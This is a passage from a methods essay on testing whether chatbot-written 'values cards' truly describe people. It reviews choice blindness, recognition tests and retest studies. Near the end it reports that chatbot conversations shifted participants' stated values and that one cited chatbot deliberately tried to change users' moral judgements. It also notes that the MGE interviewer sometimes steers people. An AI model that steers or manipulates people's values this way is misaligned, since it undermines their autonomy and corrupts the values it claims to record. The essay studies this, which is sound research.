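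Hall and colleagues then gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who did not know the participants' original answers. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. The researchers call the failure to notice a changed choice "choice blindness".

People in this experiment gave coherent reasons for positions they had rejected minutes earlier. So if Bridget sees her card and then explains at length why it fits, her explanation supports her "yes" less than it may seem to. A story she told before seeing the card is better evidence.

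Hall and colleagues hid the change in a document that participants had good reason to trust as a record of their own answers. A values card is openly a chatbot's interpretation, and the participant can ask for changes, so the 69% figure doesn't estimate how many people would accept a wrong card.

### Failing to notice and failing to object

Critics of this research question how deep the effect goes and whether people really fail to notice. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a version in Argentina before the 2015 presidential election. In the online part, 2,472 people rated 12 political statements and then saw four of their answers again, two of which the researchers had moved to the other side of the midpoint. For each of the four, participants reported how confident they were and whether they would like to change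 the answer.

Participants left 55% of the altered answers as they were. Their confidence in those answers averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers with a similar level of agreement. Rieznik and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that participants unconsciously detected the changes. It could equally come from participants who consciously doubted an answer but did not think the doubt worth acting on, since the altered answers were always close to neutral.

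Participants were then told that, according to a complex algorithm, their opinions were closer to those of the candidate they did not intend to vote for. Only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group whose answers had not been changed, which was not a statistically significant difference. None of the 56 people in a face-to-face version switched candidates. Rieznik and colleagues had modelled their experiment on a Swedish one in which false answers did shift voting intentions. In Argentina, at least, people could accept a false record of several opinions without changing the decision those opinions were supposed to inform. Someone might likewise endorse a wrong card without changing how they choose.

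Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They suspected that many people notice the change but do not mention it. They had 64 people choose between pairs of pictures on a computer. In eight of the 30 rounds, the computer showed the rejected picture as if the person had chosen it, and the experimenters asked them to explain the choice. They also measured participants' pupil size, because pupils widen when a person is surprised.

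In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters revealed the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they did not mention. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them anyway.

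The second experiment, with black-and-white photographs of faces, gave a weaker result. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, and they wrongly picked out more of the unswapped pictures. How often people silently notice a swap therefore seems to depend on how memorable their choice was. Moral opinions might be more memorable than strangers' faces, but Grassi and colleagues did not test opinions. Hall's team had also asked participants afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, and counted late reports as corrections, so their results already allow for some silent noticing.

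In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) studied whether people who accept a false answer as their own still remember their original one. Their 88 participants rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces, and the researchers then changed three of each participant's ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 changes. When told that some ratings were false and asked to recall the originals, participants gave the false rating in about 3% of cases. They recalled the exact original about as often for changed faces as for unchanged ones, although their memories drifted slightly in the direction of the change.

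These replies weaken the argument that people have no stable opinions for a card to describe, but they don't make an endorsement more trustworthy, because a person who notices a mistake and says nothing gives the same "yes" as a person who agrees. They also suggest that the remedy depends on why a person accepted a faulty card. If Bridget hasn't noticed that her card omits something, she needs a reason to look more closely, such as another card to compare it with. If she has noticed but thinks the chatbot must know what it is doing, or that complaining would be rude, she needs to hear that some cards are wrong and that pointing this out is part of her task.

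### Member checking

Qualitative researchers have long argued over member checking, in which a researcher shows participants a transcript, or an interpretation of what they said, and asks whether it is right. MGE's final step is much like this.

One argument for asking participants to check descriptions of themselves is that they can correct facts, supply conditions the researcher missed, and point out that a remark was a joke. There is also a moral argument that people should have some say in how others represent them. Sceptics answer that participants may defer to the researcher, or may have lost interest or changed their minds since the interview. Rejection is also hard to interpret, because someone may reject an accurate description that is unflattering. A description can also use concepts that a participant has never needed and cannot easily judge. For these reasons, some researchers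 treat participants' comments as further material to interpret rather than a verdict on the analysis. When a language model writes the statement, participants may also adopt its phrases as their own.

The practice is most useful when it requires something more specific than approval. The chatbot could ask Bridget about a time when she did the opposite of "Room to Own It", instead of asking whether the card represents her. If she recalled taking over when a lorry was about to leave, the card would gain a condition about deadlines. The researcher also has to act on the answer, which MGE's chatbot failed to do with the "Religious Adherence" card.

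### How much one endorsement is worth

The arithmetic for an overall endorsement rate also applies to a single "yes". Suppose, again with invented rates, that people endorse 95% of correct cards and 80% of wrong ones, and that Bridget's card has a 50% chance of being correct before she answers. Out of 200 such cards, people would endorse 95 of the 100 correct ones and 80 of the 100 wrong ones, so 95 of the 175 endorsed cards would be correct. Bridget's "yes" therefore raises the chance that her card is correct only slightly, from 50% to about 54%.

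A "no" would be more informative. People reject five of the correct cards and 20 of the wrong ones, so a rejected card has only a 20% chance of being correct. The next table keeps the acceptance rate for correct cards at 95% and varies the rate for wrong ones.

| Wrong cards that people endorse | Chance that the card is correct after a "yes" | Chance that the card is correct after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
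| 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

Asking Bridget a second time would add little. If she said yes out of politeness, or because the card would suit almost any supervisor, she will probably say yes again for the same reason.

The endorsement rate for swapped cards is missing for MGE. It would show roughly which row of the table applies, and a simple experiment could measure it. Researchers would interview everyone about the same scenario and write a card for each person, without merging similar cards. They would then show a random half of the participants their own card and the other half a randomly drawn card from another participant. Both groups would read the same introduction and answer the same questions about the whole card and each line. Each person would see only one card, so this test differs from asking people to pick their own card out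 of a set. With 250 people in each group, or 500 in total, the experiment would be about the size of the MGE trial, and a gap between endorsement rates of 95% and 80% would have a margin of error of roughly six percentage points.

Another supervisor's card may happen to be true of Bridget, so the endorsement rate for swapped cards differs slightly from the rate for wrong cards. If one swapped card in five fits the person who receives it, and people endorse 95% of the cards that fit and 80% of those that don't, they will endorse 83% of swapped cards. A third group could help show whether people endorse swapped cards because they share the values or because they agree easily. People in this group would see their own card with some lines rewritten to conflict with what they had said, much as Harris and Greene reversed people's test scores. In Bridget's case, "SIGNS that my help is turning into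 taking over" might become "MOMENTS when stepping in early spares someone an embarrassing mistake". If she endorsed that line, shared values would be a poor explanation for her agreement.

To match the conditions of a real deployment, the researchers would have to hide the swap until the end, then explain it, show participants their own cards and ask whether they had suspected anything. In a second version, they could tell everyone at the start that some cards belong to other people. If participants rejected far more swapped cards in that version, many people who endorsed them in the first version probably kept a doubt to themselves or didn't think to look for a mistake. If the rejection rate hardly changed, the more likely problem would be that the cards suit too many people for anyone to tell that a card isn't theirs.

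## Picking one's own statement out of a set

In a recognition test, the tester lays out, say, six cards and asks the participant to find the one from their own interview. Researchers call the other cards distractors. Someone who would agree with all six, even just to be polite, still has to choose one, and if they can't tell which is theirs, they will be right about one time in six.

Choosing from a set also lets people compare cards, which readers of Barnum sketches could not do. They may still prefer the most flattering card, but this preference does not raise the overall score if the tester draws the distractors at random from the other participants' cards. The owner of a flattering card is more likely to pick it correctly, but others who see it are more likely to pick it by mistake, and on average these effects cancel.

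The closest precedents come from research on judgement and from personality testing. None of them used cards written from interviews.

### Students and doctors who looked for their own policies

In research on judgement, a person's judgement policy is the set of weights they give to different pieces of information. Researchers can ask the person to state these weights, or infer them from how much each piece of information changes the person's ratings across many decisions. The stated and inferred weights often differ. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) treats both as attempts to reconstruct the policy.

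People might know their policy without being able to put numbers on it, in which case they should recognise it when they see it. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tested this in 1989 with 40 students who had rated 115 job offers, each described by 19 pieces of information. *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) reports a second study, in which 77 students rated 100 possible room-mates. According to *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), the students in both studies picked out their own policy from among other students' policies far more often than expected by chance.

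The students in the 1992 study were in four groups, which differed in whether they saw six or twelve facts about each room-mate and whether those facts were unrelated or correlated as in real life. Students recognised their own policies best in the group that saw twelve unrelated facts. This group also agreed least about the room-mates, with an average correlation of 0.41 between two students' ratings. In the group that saw twelve correlated facts, the average correlation was 0.58, and fewer students recognised their own policy even though their stated weights matched their inferred weights more closely. A student could therefore describe their own policy well and still fail to pick it out, because that also required knowing how it differed from everyone else's.

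In three of the four groups, the students found their stated policy more easily than their inferred one. Reilly and Doherty suggested that some of them simply remembered an unusual number they had given.

Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, report a similar test with 32 British family doctors, which Harries describes in more detail in her thesis. The doctors had judged how likely they would be to prescribe drugs to a long series of imaginary patients, with one task on drugs that lower cholesterol and another on drugs that prevent migraine. They had then rated how much each piece of information mattered to them. About ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of weights, one their own and 11 from randomly chosen colleagues. The doctor picked three charts that might be their own and ranked them. A doctor who guessed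 would include the right chart a quarter of the time.

| Chart the doctors were looking for | Among their three picks | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol, weights inferred from decisions | 17 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Cholesterol, weights the doctor had stated | 18 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Migraine, weights inferred from decisions | 12 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Migraine, weights the doctor had stated | 12 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
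| Expected from guessing | 7.5 of 30 | 2.5 of 30 |

The cholesterol results are well above chance. The migraine results are weaker than they look in the thesis. The relevant figure for each is the probability of 12 or more hits, which is about 0.05. The thesis gives 0.029, which is the probability of exactly 12.

The doctors had stated their migraine policies slightly more accurately than their cholesterol policies, but they picked out their own migraine policies less often. As with the students, the likely reason is that the doctors agreed with one another more about migraine, so the charts looked more alike.

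Harries also compared the doctors who picked out their inferred policy with those who didn't. If recognition came from self-knowledge, the successful doctors should have been better at stating their weights. On the cholesterol task, the average correlation between stated and inferred weights was 0.68 for the doctors who succeeded and 0.63 for those who failed, a difference that was not statistically significant. The migraine task gave a similar result. Surprisingly, the doctors who recognised their *stated* policy tended to have policies that resembled the other charts they were shown.

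Harries suggests that doctors may have looked for the chart closest to a generally accepted ideal. A doctor who had described orthodox practice ten months earlier would then find their own chart without remembering it or knowing how they prescribe. This could explain which doctors succeeded, but not by itself why so many did. The distractors were a random sample of colleagues' charts, so if all the doctors had chosen the most orthodox chart, the orthodox doctors' correct choices would have been offset by the others' errors, and the overall success rate would have stayed near a quarter.

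A more personal version of the explanation does account for the high rate. Suppose each doctor has their own idea of how to prescribe, which they stated at the time and still hold. They would pick out their stated policy, and often their inferred policy too, since the two overlap. They would be recognising that idea, which may differ from how they prescribe. Someone who picks out their values card could be doing the same.

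### What the doctors looked at and what they used

The second study by Harries, Evans and Dennis gives some support to that concern. Thirty of the doctors again judged whether they would prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug, but this time the computer hid each item of information about a patient until the doctor chose to reveal it. The researchers could therefore compare how important the doctors had said each item was, how often they looked at it, and how much it affected their decisions.

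The doctors' ratings of importance resembled the pattern of what they looked at, which differed from the pattern of what they used. Across the tasks in the thesis, only about four of the 12 or 13 available items had a measurable influence on the average doctor. On the original cholesterol task, the items that doctors overrated included high blood pressure, the patient's sex and a family history of heart disease. Harries considered and rejected the explanation that the mismatch came from the statistical method, which assumes that each item counts separately. Harries, Evans and Dennis conclude that their results are consistent with doctors knowing how much they attend to each piece of information.

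A values card lists things a person attends to. If people resemble these doctors, they may report their attention fairly accurately, but it is more doubtful that the things they list guide their choices. On most evenings, Bridget may well look for signs that her help is turning into taking over. She could therefore pick "Room to Own It" out of a hundred cards and be right about what she notices, even if the departure time of the next lorry determines nearly all her decisions. Her card would then be mostly wrong by MGE's definition of a value.

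An AI system that relied on the card would also lack the information it most needed. The chatbot asked Bridget what she pays attention to, and she may never have thought of the timetable in that way.

Revealing a box on a screen is much cruder than noticing that a colleague is embarrassed, and the doctors could reveal a box out of habit. Some items may also have a low average weight because they matter greatly for a few patients and hardly at all for the rest. The result is still a good reason not to treat successful recognition as evidence of influence, which a tester has to get from decisions.

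### People who missed their own profile

Failure to recognise a description of oneself can be just as hard to interpret, as an experiment on astrology shows. Shawn Carlson, a physicist at the University of California, tested whether people could pick out the personality description that an astrologer had written from their time and place of birth. Astrologers might attribute failure to people not knowing themselves well enough, so Carlson added a check with an established personality test (*Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, 1983; published in *Nature* in 1985 as *A double-blind test of astrology*).

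For this check, 56 volunteers answered the 480 true-or-false questions of the California Psychological Inventory (CPI), which produces a graph of scores on 18 scales such as dominance and sociability. Each volunteer later received their own graph and two from other people, with a guide to what high and low scores meant, and ranked the three by how well they fitted. A control group of 50 people ranked the same sets of graphs, none of which was their own.

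Of the 56 volunteers, 25 (45%) put their own graph first, compared with 33% expected from guessing. But 21 of the 50 controls (42%) put the same graph first, although it belonged to somebody else. Carlson concluded that the volunteers could not select their own profile better than chance.

The CPI result makes near-perfect recognition very unlikely, but it leaves open whether people recognise their profile fairly often or not at all. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about 16 percentage points in the controls' favour to 22 in the volunteers' favour. The astrological part of the experiment shows how far luck can move such figures, since 45% of the controls chose the "correct" description, compared with only 34% of the people it was meant to describe.

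Carlson listed four possible reasons for the failure. The volunteers may have found the graphs hard to relate to. Some may have recognised themselves but avoided a graph that showed traits they didn't want to admit. The CPI may measure qualities that people don't use to recognise themselves. Or people may be unable to recognise any accurate description of themselves. His data could not distinguish between these explanations. Harrison Gough, who had created the CPI, told Carlson he knew of no earlier test of this kind.

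The published criticisms mostly concern the difficulty of the task. In another part of Carlson's experiment, astrologers had to match the same kind of graph to birth charts. The psychologists McGrew and McFall (1990) argue in *A Scientific Inquiry Into the Validity of Astrology* that, since ordinary people could not pick out their own graphs, both groups may have failed for reasons unrelated to astrology, such as unfamiliar terms or the shape of the profiles. They call the results inconclusive.

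Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, points out that Carlson drew the other two graphs at random, so some sets must have contained nearly identical profiles. An astrologer who received some of the sets complained of this. This problem applies more directly to values cards. Ertel also argues that choosing between two profiles would have been easier and more precise than choosing among three, and that the sample was too small. He is partly defending astrology, in a journal devoted to unconventional science, so his reanalysis of the astrologers' results deserves some caution, but his point about similar profiles does not depend on whether astrology works.

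In a later experiment with an easier task, 52 college students completed a short personality questionnaire, the NEO Five-Factor Inventory (Wyman and Vyse, 2008, *Science versus the stars*). Three weeks later, each student saw two summaries of questionnaire results, their own and another student's (Discover Magazine, *Psychology vs Astrology*). They also saw a pair of astrological summaries. The students identified their own questionnaire results more often than chance, but not their own astrological summary. They were well short of perfect accuracy, according to Discover Magazine's *Are personality tests any more accurate than astrology?*.

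The same students had also rated how accurate the summaries were, and the ratings showed a Barnum effect for both kinds. Astrology therefore looked reasonably good in the ratings but not in the forced choice. This is about the best available evidence that a recognition test can expose a poor description that people would otherwise accept.

Values cards are in plain English, so they avoid the problem with graphs, but the rest of Carlson's difficulty still applies. His volunteers could not reliably pick out their own profiles, even though the profiles summarised their answers to 480 questions and there was some reason to think them accurate. If Bridget picks the wrong card, the tester should first check which other cards were in the set.

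### Choosing the other cards

Suppose Bridget and a hundred other supervisors have each discussed the manager whose staff keep making mistakes. A few weeks later, Bridget sees six cards and has to pick out the one with her own value statement. How much we can learn from her choice depends on how the set was put together.

The distractors should come from the same scenario as the participant's own statement. If the other five statements concern grief, homework and prayer, a participant whose statement is about work will recognize it by its topic alone. One statement from another scenario may still help check that participants are reading, provided the tester leaves it out when calculating the odds of a correct guess.

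Format can also reveal which card is Bridget's. If some cards are instructions to ChatGPT, she can rule those out, because she talked about her own conduct. All six cards should have the same form, about the same number of lines and the same level of polish. They should also predate any merging, because it is unclear who a merged card belongs to.

Bridget should not have seen the test card before, or she may pick it out just by remembering the wording. The tester can write a new card from the transcript and not show it to her until the test. But this would not test the card the project intends to use, which is the one Bridget approved. A reasonable compromise is to paraphrase that card. The tester then has to paraphrase the distractors too, or hers will stand out, and someone has to check that each paraphrase keeps the original criteria.

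A delay makes it harder for Bridget to remember the interview. Wyman and Vyse waited three weeks and Harries about ten months. A longer delay weakens her memory further but gives her more time to change her mind or change jobs. Three or four weeks seems a sensible delay to start with.

Whoever runs the test should not know which card is the right one. In Harries's first eight sessions, the experimenter might have known the doctor's chart and given it away without meaning to. Harries found no sign of this, but she sealed the remaining doctors' results in envelopes beforehand. A computer can shuffle the cards and avoid the problem.

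Even with these precautions, Bridget may pick out her own card only because she remembers what she told the chatbot. Suppose she described a loader who was delighted to have fixed a jammed scanner, and the chatbot misunderstood and wrote a card about noticing who is good with machines and giving them harder repairs. That doesn't guide her choices, but it is the only card in the set about repairs, so she remembers the scanner and picks it. She passes the test even though the card is wrong.

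Paraphrasing won't remove this clue, because the clue lies in the subject matter. One remedy is to add a distractor from Bridget's own interview. The tester uses the same transcript to write a second card that keeps the scanner and the proud loader but attributes a different value to her. If she reliably prefers the right card to this one, she is using more than her memory of the interview's topics. Because the set now contains two cards from her interview, the tester should analyse this comparison separately.

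Another remedy is to have strangers each read one participant's transcript, wait the same few weeks and then try to find that participant's card. A stranger who has read Bridget's transcript knows about the scanner but has none of her self-knowledge. If strangers find the cards as often as the participants do, the participants may be relying only on what was said in the conversation.

The opposite mistake is to count an accurate card as a failure. Suppose Bridget's set contains both "Room to Own It" and another supervisor's card, "Learning from Mistakes", which shares three of its four criteria. She might pick the other supervisor's card even though her own is also true of her, and a system that followed either one would mostly give her the same help. The students with the correlated facts and the doctors with the migraine charts had much the same difficulty.

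Removing every similar card would make the test too easy, since Bridget would only have to reject values that few supervisors hold. A better approach is to measure similarity before anyone chooses, for example with MGE's matching rules, and report results separately for similar and dissimilar sets. The tester can also ask Bridget whether any other card describes her equally well. If participants usually say yes, their cards may be accurate but do little to distinguish one person from another.

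### Forty correct out of a hundred

Suppose 100 people each choose from six cards, one of which carries their own value statement, and 40 choose correctly. If everyone had guessed, about 17 would have been right. Forty is far too many to be luck alone, but some of those 40 people will have guessed rather than recognised their statement.

The usual correction assumes that each person either recognises the card or guesses at random. If *h* is the share of correct choices and *g* is the share expected from guessing, the share who recognised their card is

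(*h* − *g*) / (1 − *g*) = (0.40 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.28.

About 28 of the 100 participants recognised their card. The other 72 guessed, and a sixth of them, or 12, guessed correctly. With a sample this small, the true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 40%.

A project might report both a 95% endorsement rate and this 28%. The figures are compatible because most of the cards could be broadly true of their owners and of many other people.

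The correction depends on the assumed guessing rate. In Carlson's experiment, a rate of one third implies that about 17% of the volunteers recognised their profile. Using the control group's score of 42% instead lowers the estimate to about 5%. A control group is especially useful when the tester has chosen the distractors by hand, because the right card may then be more attractive than the others for reasons unrelated to its owner.

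People can also reach the same total of 40 with only partial knowledge. Suppose that 40 of the 100 narrow the choice to two cards, the other 60 narrow it to three, and everybody then guesses. Each group gets 20 right on average, even though nobody has recognised their card outright.

Asking for a ranking helps to separate people with partial knowledge from people with none. If the 60 people who missed their card had no idea which one was theirs, about one in five of them, or 12, should have ranked it second. If 25 did, many had partial knowledge. Harries's doctors apparently had partial knowledge too. On the cholesterol task, 23 doctors failed to rank their inferred policy first. If they had been guessing, about four of them would have included it in their other two picks, but ten did.

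A single correct choice is fairly weak evidence that a particular person recognised their card. Of the 40 people who chose correctly, 12 guessed, so if Bridget is one of the 40, there is a 70% chance that she recognised hers. A second round with five new distractors would give much stronger evidence. On the same assumptions, all 28 people who recognised their card would find it again, but only two of the 72 who guessed would be right both times. Bridget's card would need a new paraphrase for the second round, since otherwise she could pick it out as the only card she had seen before.

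## Repeating the interview

A recognition test starts from an existing card, so Bridget might pick out "Room to Own It" every time even if a conversation on another evening would have given her a different card. To check, a tester interviews her again about the same scenario, keeping the first card out of sight, and compares the two cards. If they agree, the result doesn't depend on which story she happened to tell. If they differ, either one card leaves out something she values or her values have changed. Both possibilities matter to a project that interviews each person once and keeps the card.

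### Deciding whether two cards match

Suppose that Bridget's second interview produces this card, also invented:

> **A Fair Try**
>
> Give people a proper chance to put things right before anyone steps in.
>
> - MOMENTS when someone senses that something is off but has not yet said so
> - QUESTIONS that let a person find the fault before I name it
> - NEWCOMERS whom nobody has yet trusted with a repair
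> - STRAIN that would make a second attempt feel like a punishment

MGE's matching rule can serve as a scoring rule here, although its designers wrote it for cards from different people. Klingefjord and colleagues treat two cards as the same value only if all four of these conditions hold:

- Following either card would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things.
- Someone who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
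- The cards are about equally detailed.
- Any difference between the cards is one that their owners would call an oversight, and they would want both cards corrected to match.

Bridget's cards meet the condition about detail but fail the one about attention, because only two lines appear on both. The other two conditions depend on what she thinks. She might say that strain belongs on both cards and didn't come up the first time, which would make its absence an oversight. If she regards newcomers as a separate matter, that difference between the cards is real.

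The condition about oversights allows differences that the condition about attention rules out. MGE requires all four conditions, so Bridget's pair of cards fails, just as a pair with nothing in common would. Yet two of the four lines on each card have a counterpart on the other, which is a 50% overlap. A tester would learn more by reporting this graded score beside the strict verdict.

In MGE's trial, a language model had to guess how people would feel about a stranger's card. In a retest, both cards belong to Bridget, so the tester can ask her about them. The tester should ask her last, because someone who accepts almost any pleasant card will accept both. First, two raters who don't know whose cards they are reading should score the texts independently, and the tester should report how often the raters agree.

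Another score could be based on the Meaning Alignment Institute's looser rule, under which two cards match if they lead to the same choices. A predictor reads each card separately and works out which choice it favors in, say, 30 situations. If Bridget's two cards favor the same choice in 27 of them, the differences in wording would hardly affect what an AI system did when following either one. But the situations have to be ones that divide people. Nearly any supervisor's card would favor letting the apprentice fix his own rota, so a match there would be weak evidence that the two cards are equivalent.

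Whichever score the tester uses, a match means little if cards from different supervisors match just as often. The cards will be somewhat alike anyway, because one model writes them all in one format about one scenario. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, report how strong this likeness can be. They had 150 people each discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and measured the similarity between texts. A score of 1 means that two texts point in the same direction. Replies from the same model to different people about the same dilemma averaged 0.88 to 0.90, while the people's own messages averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Every conversation opened with the same scripted question, which probably explains part of the gap.

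The tester should therefore also compare Bridget's first card with the second cards of the other supervisors. With 100 participants, this gives 100 same-person pairs and 9,900 different-person pairs, although the 9,900 all reuse the same 200 cards and so carry much less information than 9,900 independent pairs would. Suppose that 60% of the same-person pairs match. If 5% of the different-person pairs also match, the correction for guessing from the recognition test gives (0.60 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.58. If 45% of them match, it gives only 0.27, and most of the apparent stability comes from people writing similar cards to everyone else.

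MGE's trial gives a rough lower limit on how often two different people would get the same value. The 60 conversations in which people mentioned having had or considered an abortion produced 20 values, and 22% of the conversations produced the same value, "Informed Autonomy". Two people drawn at random from this group would therefore share a value at least 6% of the time, even if the other 19 values were spread as evenly as possible.

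All these comparisons need to use the drafts from before any merging. Otherwise, Bridget could receive "Learning from Mistakes" after both interviews and look stable, even though the interviews had produced different lists.

### Separating three sources of change

A card can change because the model writes up the same conversation differently, because the conversation itself goes differently, or because the person has changed. A tester can tell these causes apart by repeating different parts of the process. The percentages in this table are invented.

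| Cards compared | What can differ | Pairs that match |
|---|---|---|
| Two drafts from one transcript | The model's selection and wording | 85% |
| Two interviews about a month apart | Also the questions, the stories and the person's mood | 60% |
| Two interviews six months or more apart | Also the person's experience and circumstances | 50% |

On these figures, drafting accounts for 15 percentage points of disagreement, the conversation for another 25, and time for another 10. Each would need a different remedy. If drafts vary, the system can write several and keep the lines that recur. If conversations vary, the chatbot needs to collect more than one story before writing. If only time makes a difference, the method may be sound, and the project needs to repeat the interviews periodically.

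Redrafting is the easiest of the three to run, because it needs no participants. Someone could try it on the one MGE conversation published in full, since the designers have released their prompts. They could generate 20 drafts of the "Religious Adherence" card and count how many include the participant's condition that it applied only to fellow Christians. If none of the drafts mentioned "loyalty and blessing", that would suggest the phrase came from another participant's card.

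To separate the effects of a short and a long gap, the tester should randomly assign people to one or the other and interview each person only twice. Someone who did all the interviews would get practice at describing their values, and explaining one's reasons can affect later behaviour. After a month, Bridget may also repeat a story because she remembers telling it, so some of the drop at six months could come from forgetting. The company behind the model may have replaced it by then too. Using the new model to draft statements from the old transcripts would show how much that matters.

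The chatbot might ask Bridget about a past decision in one interview and about someone she admires in the next. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found in six studies with 719 participants that judgements about which of two actions is more moral can reverse when researchers ask in a different but equivalent way. MGE's questions are not equivalent, so a card may change because the question did. To check, the chatbot could ask half of the returning participants the same questions as in their first interview. If their cards match more often than the other half's, the choice of questions explains part of the instability.

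### Retests of other methods

The repertory grid is an interview method that the American psychologist George Kelly set out in the 1950s. The interviewer typically names three people the participant knows and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The answer, such as "patient rather than quick to judge", is called a construct, and the participant then rates everyone on it. Like MGE, it draws out the terms in which a person sees a situation instead of supplying them. Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times, about six months apart, and described the stability of most measures as "impressive".

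This is encouraging for values interviews, but the measures concerned the structure of the grid, such as how strongly a person's ratings on different constructs correlate. A teacher could name new constructs each time and still get a similar structural score, but a values card depends on the content of those constructs.

Value questionnaires avoid the problem of comparing texts, because everyone answers the same items. One of the best known is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Respondents read 57 short descriptions of people and rate how much each one is like them. Rahman and colleagues divided the questionnaire into three sets of 19, gave all three to 100 people in one sitting, and compared the sets on four broad groups of values. Intraclass correlations, which measure agreement and equal 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 for a single set. People's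 scores therefore vary somewhat between sets of questions even in one sitting, and a gap of weeks would add any effect of mood or circumstances.

Researchers have also retested people's agreement with general moral statements. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers five areas such as fairness and loyalty, Graham and colleagues found retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 across the areas, while Curry and colleagues found 0.46 to 0.75. The Moral Judgment Interview, which measures how advanced a person's moral reasoning is, had a lower retest correlation of 0.44 in Rubin and Trotter's 1977 study. It is closer in form to a values interview than any questionnaire is, but one old result on a different quality is weak evidence about cards.

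Judgements about particular cases are no more stable than this. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, in six different dilemmas, and asked again about a week later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of participants switched sides. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires of moral statements and found that all three were about equally stable.

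*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeated the same questions many more times. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney, given facts such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. The researchers repeatedly included the same six pairs, changing the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make the repetition less obvious. They had chosen three of these pairs to be easy and three to be controversial.

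In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their own more frequent answer at least 99% of the time for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for the controversial ones. The second range overstates consistency because this measure cannot fall below 50%, even for someone who answers at random. Given how much participants varied, two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would agree only about 80% of the time. Accidental selections are unlikely to explain the differences, since participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

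Answers were less stable when people took longer or found the choice harder. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to each participant's choices, and models based on different sessions made significantly different predictions. People may therefore have weighed the facts differently from day to day. That would be a more serious problem for values cards than occasional carelessness.

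Testers learn the most about a card from controversial decisions, but people also answer these inconsistently. Researchers who use language models to simulate people treat a person's agreement with their own earlier answers as a practical ceiling on how well the models can predict that person's answers. MGE's designers deliberately chose divisive scenarios, so their interviews probably covered questions on which people's judgements are least settled.

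### A conversation that shifted reported values

Rahman and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot can itself change the values people report. Their 200 participants, all US adults, completed three phases in one session, which took a median of 29 minutes. In each phase, they read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote advice for that person, and completed one of the 19-item sets from Schwartz's questionnaire. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

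The groups differed only in the second phase. Before writing their advice, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 people read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the output of the same three models. It restated considerations already in the dilemma.

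The main outcome was how much more weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, than to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who talked with ChatGPT shifted towards personal values by 0.43 points relative to the group that read the text. The shift was 0.38 points with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These shifts were 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations of participants' first-phase scores. They came mainly from self-enhancement, the group of values concerned with success and status. People's unadjusted ratings of concern for others and related values hardly fell.

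By the end of the third phase, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. About a third of this narrowing came from the reading group, whose scores kept drifting towards personal values, rather than from the other groups returning to normal. Reading dilemmas and giving advice may move people slightly towards personal values even without a conversation.

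The conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra thinking time could have caused some of the shift. Participants were advising strangers, whereas MGE's chatbot asks people about their own lives. But an interview-based project writes its card and asks for approval at the end of a conversation, when the shift in this experiment was largest. The advice participants wrote later also shared more words and ideas with what their own model had told them than with what the same model had told someone else about the same dilemma.

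A one-day gap between interviews would probably be enough for a shift like this to fade, but a chatbot that steers people, as MGE's sometimes does, may have longer effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot that was trying to change people's moral judgements had effects for two weeks. They also cite a 30-minute exercise aimed at people's values whose effects were still detectable after four weeks. A month or slightly more is therefore a safer minimum, and short enough that few people's values will have changed much in other ways.

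Waiting before the second interview solves only part of the problem, because Bridget's two cards may agree only because both conversations pushed her in the same direction. Comparing her cards with other people's accounts for a push that affects everyone, but it would miss one specific to her, which might occur if the chatbot responds to her in the same way each time. For projects that use a language model to find out people's values, Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, measuring them by some independent method, or checking again after a delay. Bridget could write a few paragraphs about a recent mistake on her shift before she talks to the chatbot, and raters could then look for the card's criteria in them.

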